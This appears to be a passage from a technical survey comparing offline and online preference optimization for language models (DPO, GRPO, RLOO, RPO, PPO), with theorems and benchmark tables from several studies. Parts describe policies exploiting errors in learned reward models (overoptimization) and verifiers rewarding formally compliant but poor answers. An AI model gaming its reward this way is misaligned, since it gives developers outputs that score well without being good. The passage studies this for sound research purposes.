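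$$n_{\text{offline}} \sim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \sim \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\,\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives 100,000 pairs for offline DPO and about 3,900 for online DPO. Each round brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch is more informative. The theorem covers a simplified kind of policy and assumes that someone labels every new pair according to the true preferences.

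Online sampling doesn't remove the initial obstacle. Both methods need roughly $C$ pairs before they can learn much, and a response the policy never generates can't appear in its training data. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2026 survey, accordingly describes online preference optimization as mainly reshaping what a model can already do. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports that the most useful kind of data changes during alignment. Pan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on a model's own responses can make DPO unstable.

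### Keeping the policy close to the reference model

Fresh responses have a second use, which is to measure the KL penalty where the policy actually is. Song and colleagues, whose three-response example showed how a DPO policy can drift without limit, state the general condition in terms of coverage. Global coverage means that for every policy $\pi$

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{global}}$$

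Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\epsilon$ on the reference model's responses, the policy falls short of the best one by at most order $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The constant $C$ is the global one for DPO and the smaller local one for reinforcement learning with fresh responses. Without global coverage, DPO can perform arbitrarily badly.

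Developers can't tell from the theorem how much they would gain in practice, because the local constant can also be enormous. This constant applies to all policies within the KL limit for reinforcement learning, $2R'/\beta$, which is 40 for a maximum reward $R'$ of 1 and $\beta = 0.05$. A policy that always gives one particular response stays within this limit even if the reference model gives that response with probability $e^{-40}$, or about 4 in a billion billion.

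The practical benefit is clearer from HyPO, which is DPO plus a KL penalty on fresh, unscored responses. When the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct were trained on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. DPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0 to 28.4, and HyPO raised it to 30.7. Fresh responses therefore helped here even though nothing scored them.

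### Online DPO against GRPO

To separate the effect of sampling from that of the update rule, researchers need to give both methods fresh responses and the same scorer. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with DPO and GRPO, a PPO variant without a value model. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on math problems, where a program checked the final answer, and on open-ended user requests, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses.

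The offline runs also trained on the model's own responses, but the model wrote all of them before training began. The offline and online DPO runs had the same scorer and started with the same model writing responses, so comparing them isolates the effect of fresh responses better than using a dataset from elsewhere would. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval 2 results below, and GPT-4o judged those on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

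| Method | Steps between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No further training* | – | *47.4* | *33.9* | *27.3* | *27.8* |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
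| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO gained roughly twice as much as offline DPO on all four benchmarks. On Math500, for example, it gained 11.3 points, compared with 6.3 for offline DPO. For math, it was enough to update the model that generated responses once every 100 steps, consistent with Tang's finding that slightly outdated responses do no harm. On open-ended requests, the researchers found training too unstable at that interval.

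Replacing online DPO with GRPO had a smaller and less consistent effect. The scores differed by less than a point on the two math benchmarks, while GRPO was 7.9 points behind on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.9 points ahead on Arena-Hard. The similarity makes sense because both methods raise the probability of better responses and lower that of worse ones from the same batch. GRPO computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's own reward. If three of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. Online DPO picks one correct and one wrong answer at random and raises the probability of the correct one relative to the wrong one.

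Lanchantin and colleagues also tried forming every possible pair of correct and wrong answers, and adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. Neither change substantially changed the reward on held-out math problems.

The experiment doesn't test every part of PPO's update rule. It used GRPO, which has no value model and gives every token in a response the same advantage. The researchers also took only one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect. Clipping may matter when developers reuse responses. In one of Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks, PPO performed about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, which they attribute to the limits PPO places on outdated samples.

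Some settings also changed along with the sampling method. For math, the online and semi-online DPO runs regularly updated the reference model, while the offline run kept it fixed. These updates may explain part of the math gain, especially since online DPO's responses collapsed to very short ones without them. The open-ended DPO runs all kept the reference model fixed, and fresh responses had just as clear an advantage there. GRPO used a weaker KL penalty than DPO on both tasks. The study's standard errors measure variation between sampled answers or judgments, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

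The online DPO model trained only on user requests improved on open-ended tasks but scored 35.0 on Math500, 12.4 points below the starting model. Its responses also grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, although the researchers corrected for this when selecting checkpoints. Sampling from the current model makes it better at producing whatever the scorer rewards, which can reflect the scorer's biases.

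### Larger and smaller gaps in 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on Qwen 2.5 models using the GSM8K math problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a GRPO variant solved 58.0% of the test problems and offline DPO solved 49.1%, up from 31.2% for the starting model. The choice of loss mattered much less when the preference pairs were fixed. In a comparison of 20 losses, no alternative was significantly better than DPO.

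The GRPO variant's 8.9-point lead can't be attributed to sampling alone, because the loss also changed. Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions reached 54.4% without sampling from the policy. On MATH, a harder benchmark that the models had not trained on, all five methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of one another, and the GRPO variant ranked fourth.

Training on fresh responses doesn't make up for a bad update rule. Of two other versions of GRPO, one solved 39.6% of the GSM8K problems and the other only 5.2%, far below the starting model. Lanchantin's results therefore support only the claim that two update rules that both work can give similar results when trained on similar responses. Li did not run any online method at 7 billion parameters, where the ranking of the offline methods changed completely.

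### Fresh responses need a scorer

Responses newly sampled from the policy have no preference labels. People can't label each batch during training, so online DPO needs a reward model, an AI judge or a program that checks answers. A developer who moves from offline to online DPO on a human preference dataset therefore usually adds an explicit reward at the same time. HyPO avoids this only because it never scores the responses it samples.

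Lanchantin's team held the scorer fixed, so their results show how much fresh responses add with that scorer, not with a worse one. In Tang's experiments, the proxy preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that with an imperfect labeller, online DPO converges to the labeller's preferences instead of the true ones. The iterative DPO experiment by Lin and colleagues also suggests that the benefit of fresh responses depends on the scorer, since extra rounds on them helped much more with an explicit reward model than with DPO's implicit reward.

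This may be one reason why fresh responses added five points on Math500 in Lanchantin's study, while PPO beat DPO by an average of only 0.7 points in Ivison's. A program that checks answers adds reliable information about every new response. The reward models in Ivison's main comparison were trained on the same pairs as DPO and could pass on their mistakes. The studies also differ in their models, benchmarks and sources of offline responses, so the two figures don't measure the same effect.

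When a model is trained on its own responses, whether it improves can depend on how those responses are scored. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that processes both images and text, on its own responses and compared two ways of selecting the pairs. Selecting them by outcome lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8. Selecting them with an AI judge that checked each response against a list of criteria written for that question raised the average from 81.1 to 82.7.

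## What happens when reward source, sampling and loss are changed separately?

PPO's advantage over DPO could come from its reward model, its use of fresh responses sampled during training, or its update rule, and most experiments that change one of these also change another. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied them separately in a series of runs at Nvidia. Fresh responses clearly helped when the reward model that scored them was also the one that defined a good answer. When the reward model was instead learned from the preference pairs, the policy did much worse than one trained with DPO. Ivison and colleagues, by contrast, had found PPO slightly ahead of DPO on the same labelled data.

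### One loss for several methods

DPO uses only the information that one response is better than the other. Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) also uses how much better it is, according to an explicit reward $r^\star$. Write $m$ for the margin between the implicit rewards of the two responses, and $g$ for the gap between their explicit rewards, multiplied by a scale factor $\eta$:

$$m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r),\qquad g=\eta\,\big[r^\star(x,y_c)-r^\star(x,y_r)\big]$$

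Training moves $m$ toward $g$. One version of the loss is the squared distance $\tfrac12(m-g)^2$. The other turns both numbers into preference probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them:

$$\sigma(g)\log\frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(m)}+\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(g)}{1-\sigma(m)}$$

DPO is the KL version with an infinite gap for every pair. This makes $\sigma(g)$ equal to 1, so the second term vanishes, leaving $-\log\sigma(m)$ to minimize. IPO is the squared version with every gap set to ½.

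A gradient step on the KL version raises the margin $m$ in proportion to $\sigma(g)-\sigma(m)$, where $g$ is the target gap. At a margin of 0.5, this factor is 0.109 for a target gap of 1 and −0.073 for a gap of 0.2, so in the second case training narrows the margin. DPO's factor is 0.378 in both cases, so it keeps widening the margin even when the two responses are almost equally good.

RPO matches SimPO less closely. SimPO drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Sun and colleagues match the two only if SimPO's target margin is zero and RPO uses a stand-in reference model whose log-probabilities are proportional to response length, which they acknowledge isn't a valid probability distribution. Even then the losses differ, because using this reference model subtracts a multiple of the length from the response's log-probability, whereas SimPO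 divides by the length.

RPO can also use $K$ responses to the same prompt. If the current policy writes them, the squared version has the same gradient as RLOO, the policy gradient method that uses the other responses' average reward as its baseline instead of a value model. The push on the log-probability of response $k$ is proportional to

$$u_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}u_j,\qquad u_k=\eta\,r^\star(x,y_k)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)$$

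where $u_k$ is the reward minus a KL penalty for that response. The KL version replaces this difference with a difference between two sets of probabilities, one computed from the explicit rewards and one from the implicit rewards.

Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 at the start of training. RLOO gives the best response a weight of +1 in the update and the others −0.33, while the KL version gives them +0.23 and −0.08. If the best response's reward is 10 instead, RLOO's weights grow tenfold, but the KL version's only reach +0.75 and −0.25, so one extreme score can't dominate its update.

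### A judge that defines the right answer

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to compare algorithms, because the preferences in the training data may have little to do with what the benchmark measures. Sun and colleagues therefore used one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, both to label the training pairs and to score the final policies. These scores measure how well an algorithm satisfied the preferences behind its labels, but not whether those preferences were good. In a pilot run, the reward model's scores rose clearly during training, while MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show a trend.

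The policies were Llama 3 8B and 70B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 100,000 responses from a larger Nvidia model. Each SFT model generated several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The response the judge ranked highest became the chosen one, and a random one became the rejected one. The win rates below show how often the judge preferred the trained policy to the SFT model on 1,024 new prompts, so 50% means no change. The 8B figures average three runs, and the 70B figures come from single runs.

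| Loss | Responses | Labels or scores from | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Offline | Judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | Offline | Judge | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | Offline | Judge | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO, KL version | Offline | Judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| RPO, squared version | Offline | Judge | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| RPO, KL version | Online | Judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RLOO | Online | Judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
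| RPO, KL version | Online | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| RLOO | Online | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

All RPO and RLOO rows use four responses per prompt. With the KL loss held fixed, moving from offline to online sampling raised the 8B win rate from 70.2% to 78.6%. Replacing the judge with a reward model learned from the preference data then lowered it to 57.3%. At 70B, the same two changes moved the win rate from 77.1% to 85.7% and then to 52.9%. Online sampling added about 8.5 points at both sizes, while switching to the learned reward model removed 21 points at 8B and 33 at 70B.

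More data doesn't explain the benefit of online sampling, at least for the 70B model. Its online runs covered at most 13% of the prompts, while the offline runs made a full pass through them.

The effect of the loss depended on model size and sampling. At 8B, the squared version trailed the KL version by 10.1 points offline but by only 0.7 online. At 70B, it trailed by 1.0 point offline and 7.2 online, where several of its runs crashed partway through. As a result, even with the true judge and fresh responses, RLOO scored below offline DPO at 70B (78.5% versus 81.7%).

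None of the other offline losses clearly beat DPO. SimPO was 1.1 points ahead at 8B, which is within the margin of error, and 2.1 points behind at 70B. This agrees with Li's comparison of 20 losses. Li likens the result to an earlier one for generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, where most variants failed to beat the original in controlled tests. KTO, however, was clearly worse than DPO at both sizes.

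Sampling new responses periodically can work as well as sampling them continuously. Sun and colleagues also ran the offline KL version in three rounds at 70B, each with new responses from the latest policy and new labels from the judge. The win rate rose from 75.9% to 85.2% and then 90.3%. Three rounds of the online version gave 85.7%, 88.3% and 90.1%, so continuous sampling no longer had an advantage on these prompts by the third round. Each round also reset the reference model, which let the policy move further from its starting point.

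### The conflict with the PPO results

With the same preference data, DPO beat online training on a learned reward by 13 points at 8B and 29 at 70B. The judge's average scores give an even bleaker picture. The learned reward raised them by a third as much as DPO did at 8B, and by a tenth as much at 70B. Yet PPO with a learned reward model had beaten DPO on all five datasets in the 2024 comparison. The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

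| | PPO study, 2024 | Known-judge study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | TÜLU 2 13B | Llama 3 8B and 70B after SFT |
| Responses in the pairs | From other models and from people | From the SFT model itself |
| Learned reward model | 13B | Same size as the policy |
| Online algorithm | PPO, with a value model | RLOO and RPO, without one |
| Passes over the data | DPO three, PPO one | Offline one, online 70B at most 0.13 |
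| Evaluation | 11 benchmarks | The judge that labelled the pairs |

The source of the responses probably explains some of the conflict between the two studies. In the 2025 study, DPO trained on the SFT model's own responses, which gave it part of the benefit that only PPO had in the earlier study. This would shrink or remove the advantage of online training, but it doesn't explain why online training did so much worse.

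Overoptimization explains that, at least in outline. Sun and colleagues saw the learned reward model's score keep rising while the judge's score fell. They also used the judge to choose the best checkpoint, which should have limited the damage, so the policy evidently learned little of value before it began to exploit the reward model's errors.

It is less clear why the reward models were so easy to exploit. Sun's team trained each for one pass, starting from the SFT model, and left better methods to future work. They do not report how accurately the reward models ranked held-out pairs. The 8B reward model used the Bradley–Terry loss, but the 70B one used regression, which normally fits numerical scores. The 70B reward model may therefore have had more information than DPO, but it still did worse.

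Tuning is another possible cause. Sun and colleagues list ranges for the KL coefficient without separating runs with the judge from runs with a learned reward model. If the two produce scores on different scales, the same coefficient restrains the policy by different amounts. A penalty that worked well with a flawless judge could easily be too weak for a flawed reward model. Ivison and colleagues, by contrast, tuned PPO with learned reward models from the start, and their results also dropped sharply when they weakened the penalty.

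Errors in the reward model also lower the score more when the judge that labelled the preference data scores the final policy, because every departure from that judge's preferences counts. A math or coding benchmark measures something else, so a policy can exploit flaws in its reward model without losing many points. It can also gain points from behavior that wasn't specifically rewarded in the labels, like the step-by-step solutions of the 2024 PPO models.

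A newer comparison by He and colleagues falls between these two results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of three losses, first offline and then online, with a trained reward model choosing the pairs online. They also trained it with four reinforcement learning methods, one of which, DAPO, has neither a value model nor a KL penalty. They used GPT-5.2 to compare the trained models' responses with the SFT model's. For HH-RLHF, they also scored the responses with Skywork, a public reward model.

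| Method | HH-RLHF win rate | HH-RLHF reward | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 84.3% | 6.6 | 68.7% |
| DPO, online | 81.7% | 7.5 | 69.3% |
| IPO, offline | 84.5% | 8.5 | 72.4% |
| IPO, online | 83.4% | 8.9 | 74.6% |
| SimPO, offline | 83.0% | 6.7 | 71.8% |
| SimPO, online | 81.2% | 7.9 | 74.0% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.8 | 72.8% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 8.6 | 70.6% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.2 | 73.3% |
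| DAPO | 82.8% | 9.0 | 68.5% |

On UltraFeedback, online training raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 0.6 to 2.2 points with each loss. On HH-RLHF, it lowered the win rate by 1.1 to 2.7 points, though the reward model gave the online-trained policies higher scores. PPO beat DPO by 4.1 points on UltraFeedback but lost to it by 3.4 on HH-RLHF. A learned reward therefore doesn't have to cause a collapse like the one in the known-judge study, but whether it helps can depend on the dataset and even on who evaluates the same responses.

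The choice of loss had little effect when the reward and the sampling were the same. When He and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the online versions of DPO, IPO and SimPO earned nearly the same reward as the reinforcement learning methods at a given distance from the reference model. At large distances, the policies of both groups ranked fewer than half of held-out human preference pairs correctly.

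He and colleagues also tested fresh responses without an explicit reward model, a combination that the known-judge study left out. Their method, Ultra-DPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a reinforcement learning term that scores the policy's new responses with its own implicit reward. It reached 87.8% on HH-RLHF and 77.9% on UltraFeedback, higher than anything in the table. The added term pushes the policy further in directions it has already taken, so it needs a KL penalty. When that penalty was close to zero, the policy moved rapidly away from the reference model and the win rate fell. The labelled pairs may have kept the implicit reward useful, because it helped very little in the iterative DPO experiment by Lin and colleagues, which did not use such pairs in the later rounds.

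### When both routes lead to the same policy

In theory, it is odd that learning a reward model first helps. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that it makes no difference under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, where a policy's reward for a response is its log-probability.

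The proof is short in the simplest case, which has no reference model and rewards the policy for entropy, or randomness, instead. Fitting a reward to the preference pairs gives some best reward $\hat r$, and fitting a policy directly gives some best policy $\hat\pi$. Both minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximizes

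$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]+\mathrm{H}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The maximum is zero, and only the policy $\hat\pi$ reaches it. With a reference model, the same argument leads from the reward model to the DPO policy, provided the network can represent that policy.

The result holds for any number of pairs and any coverage, but it assumes that both methods find their exact optimum. Swamy and colleagues also argue from information theory that a reward model can lose information about human preferences but not add any, because it learns about them only from the pairs. Responses sampled from the policy don't add any either, since they contain no human judgments.

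### Summarization with DPO as the only optimizer

To find out what breaks the equivalence in practice, Swamy's team trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO with the same settings for offline and online training. The explicit reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, with one extra layer to output a score, and was trained on the same preference pairs. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The policy generated all the summaries before training began, so this is one round of iterative DPO.

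Online training beat offline training by about 10 to 12 points when GPT-4o judged the outputs, and the gap stayed roughly constant with less preference data. Adding an online round after offline DPO also improved the policy more than a second offline pass over the data did. GPT-4o's bias as a judge can't fully explain the advantage, because the online policy also scored better on the regularized likelihood objective, which involves no judge.

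Swamy and colleagues then consider others' explanations for the gap between offline and online training. They accept that DPO's weak control over the KL divergence contributes to it. But adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, as HyPO does, doesn't close the gap completely, and their own offline and online runs used the same form of regularization. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training brought almost no improvement, which is evidence against the explanation that extra samples simply make the optimization easier.

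Another explanation is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. The human-labelled summaries came from many models, so Swamy's team replaced them with summaries from the SFT model, labelled by GPT-4o. An online round after offline DPO still improved the policy, which counts against this explanation.

In the same experiment, online training from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO. Swamy's team find this unsurprising, since both methods trained on the SFT model's summaries and differed only in who labelled them. But it suggests that much of the original gap came from training on the policy's own responses, as one would expect from the shuffled-data test by Tang and colleagues. GPT-4o had also replaced people as the labeller, which could have helped offline DPO because GPT-4o judged the outcome too. The information argument doesn't exclude a benefit from sampling,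 because it applies to exact optimization, and fresh responses could still help an imperfect optimizer use the information it has.

The explicit reward models were also more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues had found no difference. An implicit reward without a reference model fell in between. The three ranked in the same order when they were used to pick the best of many summaries. Swamy and colleagues conclude that better generalization describes the advantage of explicit reward models but doesn't explain it, because the explicit and implicit models all started from the same network and learned from the same pairs.

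### Is judging simpler than writing?

"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" explains this result by a generation–verification gap, meaning that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write. Training a reward model on the preference pairs tends to find a simple rule for judging summaries. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches all policies.

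Suppose a million policies are possible, but only a thousand of them are best under some simple reward. In standard learning theory, the data needed to choose reliably grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so searching only those thousand would halve it. Swamy's team argue that this saving is possible even though a reward model is as large a network as the policy and could represent just as many functions. They say large networks tend to learn simple functions when simple ones fit, and that their size does not increase the data they need.

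Swamy and colleagues prove that, again under ideal conditions, DPO would reach the same policy as the two-stage method if it could search only the restricted set. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction other than training a reward model first.

If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. In tests, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. If online training helps because judging is easier than writing, its advantage should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. With two-word summaries, an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by about one point at most.

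The last test instead made judging harder. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the response in the same order. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

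The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward model has no access to the reference summary of a new post and so probably predicts this score badly. Under almost any theory, online training with a bad reward model should fail. The two-word test has a similar weakness, because very short summaries may leave less room for any method to improve. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one they could not refute, not as proven. Their explanation also has to be about the policy rather than the accuracy of the implicit reward, since Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian cycle experiment showed that a DPO model can judge answers almost perfectly without being able to write a single correct one.

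### What a policy has to know at every token

Shi and colleagues give a more precise reason why a policy may be harder to learn than a reward. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to anticipate how well each choice will turn out. For the best policy, the value of choosing token $y_t$ is

$$q^\star(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\Big[\exp\big(q^\star(s\mid x,y_{\le t})/\beta\big)\Big]$$

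where $s$ is the next token. At the last token, the value is simply the reward of the whole response.

Suppose a two-token answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\beta=0.5$. The reference model completes the answer correctly 50% of the time after the first token A, but only 10% of the time after B. The formula gives A a value of 0.72 and B a value of 0.25. A reward model only has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, whereas DPO has to fit values that also depend on how often the reference model completes the answer correctly. B's value would rise if the reference model became better at finishing from B.

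This also removes any simplicity in the reward. In the sparse task that Shi's team constructed, the reward depends on only a few features, but the values usually depend on all of them. With 10,000 preference pairs and 100 features, 5 of which affect the reward, the error is of order 0.002 for the best reward estimator and 0.01 for DPO, ignoring constants. But computing that estimator requires checking every small set of features, which is usually too slow in practice. For the efficient alternative, the proof guarantees only an error of order 0.05, which is no better than DPO's. The theorem therefore shows that learning an explicit reward can need less data, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward model training does.

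A small experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the practical claim. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about safety or general quality. With fewer pairs, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both tasks. This suggests that implicit rewards don't need less data, at least outside math and code.

Shi's team also restricted the policy and the reward model, first separately and then together, using a public reward model as the true reward. When half of the policy's layers were frozen and the true reward was available, reinforcement learning beat online DPO. When the whole policy could learn but only the reward model's last block and output layer could be trained, online DPO did better. Reinforcement learning also did worse when both were restricted, which the team attributes to an especially weak reward model.

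Shi and colleagues prove that if the policy network can't represent the best policy, online DPO can remain worse than reinforcement learning, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring the two objectives together. If the policy and reward networks are too limited in exactly the same way, ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning reach equally good policies, and online DPO can beat both. That advantage doesn't carry over to training with a learned reward model, because their online DPO receives true preference labels for every new pair.

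The theory is compatible with the conflicting results of the PPO and known-judge studies, which limits how much it explains. Shi's team interpreted Ivison and colleagues' results as showing that reinforcement learning benefits from a good reward model, and a similar interpretation would imply that the learned rewards in the known-judge study were weak. But both studies trained reward models of about the policy's size on the same pairs as DPO, so the finite-sample argument would favor the explicit reward in both. Without comparable measurements of reward accuracy on the policies' own responses, the rewards can be labeled "good" or "weak" only from the outcome those labels are meant to explain.

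### Credit for individual tokens

None of these designs isolates the effect of PPO's value model, which lets the algorithm raise the probability of some tokens in a response and lower that of others. Sun and colleagues list this as a limitation, because RPO gives every token in a response the same learning signal. Swamy and colleagues used DPO throughout, and the theory of Shi and colleagues assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for its reward, regardless of the algorithm.

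Assigning credit to each token separately could matter most in long responses where one mistake spoils an otherwise good answer. Without it, an update lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the mistake, and only averaging over many responses can separate the two. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that groups of tokens with larger and smaller advantages play different roles in PPO training. They also found that DPO's gradient steps consistently made the final model's responses more likely, while PPO's mostly pointed in unrelated directions, which they interpret as exploration. Neither finding measures how much quality a policy would lose without token-level advantages.

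There is some evidence that finer feedback helps. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) describes a version of PPO that combines a reward for each token, taken from a DPO-trained model, with a score for the whole response from a 1-billion-parameter reward model. This version beat standard PPO, which used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, on every benchmark tested. But it changed both the source and the frequency of the reward, so we can't attribute the gain to frequency alone.

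The comparison by He and colleagues is closer to a test of the value model, since RLOO, GRPO and DAPO don't use one. On UltraFeedback, PPO beat RLOO by 2.3 points and DAPO by 4.4, but on HH-RLHF it trailed RLOO by 3.7 and DAPO by 1.9. It was slightly behind GRPO on both datasets. PPO's win rate on HH-RLHF also varied more between runs than any other method's. The results give no sign that token-level credit consistently helps on ordinary chat data, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the methods also apply the KL penalty differently.

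Token-level advantages may be more useful when developers reuse responses for several updates. PPO corrects for outdated responses one token at a time, and Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind this correction requires an advantage for each step. The proof therefore doesn't cover GRPO, so they didn't reuse responses in their GRPO runs, which also left this possible strength of PPO untested.

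## Do the findings hold in later training recipes?

Most of the controlled comparisons of preference tuning used models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters. Developers' reports show whether the findings hold when the goal is to build the best possible model. The report on Olmo 3, an open model family from late 2025, confirms that DPO still helps strong reasoning models and that DPO depends on contrast between chosen and rejected responses. It offers little evidence about the gap between DPO and PPO, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage uses a different algorithm and mostly different rewards.

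This change in rewards began with Tülu 3 in late 2024. Its recipe was SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, applied the recipe to models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that large-scale reinforcement learning became the centerpiece in 2025, and that developers in 2026 train many specialist models and merge them into one. A developer may choose DPO because it takes little compute or is familiar, so its use in these recipes isn't evidence that it works better than PPO.

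### When a program supplies the reward

The basic idea of RLVR, as *STAIF* (2026) describes it, is that if a program can check the outcome, its output of 0 or 1 can serve as the reward, so no learned reward model is needed. In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the math verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer, the code verifier runs test cases, and the instruction verifier checks whether the response meets every constraint in the prompt.

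The reward models in Ivison and colleagues' main comparison learned from the same labels as DPO, but a verifier adds new information, such as the correct answer to each problem. If RLVR beats DPO, that information may explain the entire difference. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO came within a point of GRPO on math when both used the same verifier.

The Olmo 3 models are trained with both verifiers and a language model judge. About 80% of the 105,000 prompts for the reasoning models' reinforcement learning are math, coding or instruction-following tasks. The other 20% are general chat, where the judge, Qwen3 32B, scores each response between 0 and 1. The algorithm builds on GRPO but drops the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues write that this doesn't cause overoptimization or instability. Weakening the penalty hurt Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, but those runs optimized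 a learned reward model, which is probably easier to exploit than a check of the final answer.

Verifiers can still reward the wrong thing. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on instruction-following tasks, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. A response can meet every formal constraint and still be a poor answer. Training on a mixture of tasks kept both scores high. The mixture produced lower rewards in each domain than training on that domain alone, but benchmark results were no worse. Even a checkable reward is therefore an imperfect measure of how good the model has become.

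Adding a learned reward to a checkable one doesn't necessarily help either. *G3PO* (2026) combined a check of the final answer with a process reward model, which scores the reasoning. Under GRPO, the combination rarely gave the best results on math benchmarks, possibly because a wrong solution with a high process score can receive a larger advantage than a correct one. *G3PO* proposes its own way of combining the two rewards, so the simple combination serves partly as a baseline for it to beat.

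### Preference data for a stronger model

Olmo 3 Think writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. For its DPO stage, Ettinger and colleagues followed the delta learning hypothesis, taking every chosen response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter development model, they compared DPO on these pairs with further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

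| Model | Average of 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen responses) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected responses) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| *SFT model* | *70.3* | *58.8* | *67.0* | *79.7* |
| Further SFT on chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses made the model worse on all ten benchmarks, while DPO on the same responses improved seven of them and averaged 8.4 points higher. In Pan and colleagues' special case, where the model kept producing the rejected responses, the two methods gave nearly the same result. The rejected responses evidently contribute much more when they come from a far weaker model.

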